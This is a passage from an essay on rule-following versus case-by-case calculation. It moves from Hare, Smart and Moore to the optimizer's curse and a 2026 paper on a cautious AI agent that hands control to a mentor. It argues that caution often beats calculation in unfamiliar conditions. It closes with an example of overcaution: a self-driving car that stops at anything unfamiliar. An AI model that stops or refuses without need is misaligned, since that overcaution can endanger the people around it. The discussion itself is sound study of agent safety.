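Moral philosophers have long argued about when a person should set aside a good rule. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, counting everyone equally. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare accepted this but denied that people should usually try to calculate which act that is.

Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles from their upbringing, such as keeping promises, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they work out what would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. He placed real people somewhere between an imagined "archangel", who has unlimited knowledge and no bias and can always think critically, and a "prole", who never can.

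On this view, people use critical thinking to select the principles worth teaching, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer selects a program for all the situations a machine will meet. They also use it to settle conflicts between principles, as when keeping a promise to meet a friend would mean leaving an injured stranger by the road, and to deal with cases so unusual that nobody considered them when choosing the principles.

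The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart attacked strict rule-following in a 1956 essay, *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*. He imagined a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. He agreed that people should follow it when they have no time to calculate or can't trust themselves to be impartial. But if someone has worked out the consequences correctly and knows that breaking the rule would do more good this time, Smart thought it monstrous to say they should still obey, and he called such obedience "rule worship".

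One reply is that people misjudge which cases are exceptions. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a person should always keep a generally useful rule, because the rule is more likely to be right in a given case than the person's belief that the case is an exception.

Some invented numbers show when Moore's argument works. Suppose a rule is wrong in 1% of cases. A careful person recognises 90% of these exceptions, but also mistakes 5% of ordinary cases for exceptions. The chance that a suspected exception is real is:

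(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%

This person should break the rule only if the good done by breaking it in a real exception is more than 5.5 times the harm done by breaking it in a false one. If the good and harm are equal, she should never break it.

Now suppose that conditions change and the rule is wrong in 30% of cases. If her judgement is as good as before, 89% of the exceptions she suspects are real, and she should usually act on them. Moore's argument is therefore weaker after a large shift than in familiar conditions, provided the person's judgement is no worse after the shift.

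This argument shows that people rarely know a case is an exception while conditions stay the same. It doesn't answer Smart on his own terms, because he was describing someone who does know. People's errors are also biased, since they are quicker to find exceptions that suit them. Someone who breaks promises whenever her calculations favour it may lose other people's trust, a loss her calculations could easily leave out.

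Hare could accept much of this, since his critical level allows for exceptions. But he advised against looking for them under pressure. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, doubted that anyone could live on both levels. A person who sees honesty as a useful device when she thinks critically may find it hard to see lying as simply wrong in everyday life. Professional habits give some reason to doubt this psychological claim. Pilots follow checklists strictly in flight, though they know that a committee wrote and may revise them.

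### When a cautious rule does better than calculation

Calculating is a safe alternative to a failed rule only if the agent's model of the world is still accurate. In the earlier break-even example, the rule was worth 6.9 in new conditions and searching used up 2 units. If outdated beliefs led the agent to choose an option worth less than 8.9, it would do better to keep the failed rule.

An agent that compares many options is also likely to have overestimated the value of the one it ranks highest. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is the same effect as regressional Goodhart, with the agent's own estimate as the proxy, and it gets worse as the errors in its estimates grow.

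Suppose an agent can either follow an old rule that reliably yields a value of 1 or choose among 100 options whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent's estimates of those values have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in familiar conditions and 1 in new ones.

| | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate, on average | 1.28 | 2.80 |
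| True value of that option, on average | 1.23 | 0.56 |

In familiar conditions, calculation beats the rule by 0.23, before accounting for the time and effort of calculating. In new conditions, calculation looks much better than the rule but is worse. An agent that knew the size of its errors could correct for this by multiplying its estimates by 0.2. It would then see that the best option was worth only about 0.56 and keep the rule. But an agent in unfamiliar conditions is unlikely to know how large its errors have become. If the rule's value had also fallen, to 0.4 for example, calculating would still be better.

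The case for caution is stronger when a mistake is permanent. Suppose an action gains 1 unit if it goes well and loses 100 if it goes badly. It is worth taking only if the chance of it going badly is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. An experienced agent might be able to tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, but an agent in new conditions usually can't. If it thinks the two equally likely, the action has an expected value of about −0.26, and a simple rule such as "leave it alone" does better.

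*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that becomes cautious in this way. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its designers have it treat a very large loss, −L, as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It normally chooses the action with the highest expected value, but hands control to a trusted mentor if that value falls to −1 or below.

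For a simplified example, let L be 100 and suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.9 if nothing goes wrong. It will call the mentor when it thinks the chance of a lasting disaster has reached about 1.9%, because:

0.981 × 0.9 + 0.019 × (−100) ≈ −1

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, so that it can learn from the mentors' better ideas. The chance of starting a handover falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all of the time. They also prove that it won't cause an unprecedented event unless a mentor does so first, provided that a short enough computer program could recognise the event.

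This agent relies on the mentors to identify the underlying value in a new situation, so it depends on their being safe and available. It is also a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly, because it weighs infinitely many possible explanations of what it has seen.

A cautious rule can also fail in new conditions. The animals in Trimmer and colleagues' simulation hid from harmless tourists until they ran low on food. A self-driving car that stops whenever it meets something unfamiliar may be safe in a car park, but on a motorway the driver behind may not stop in time.
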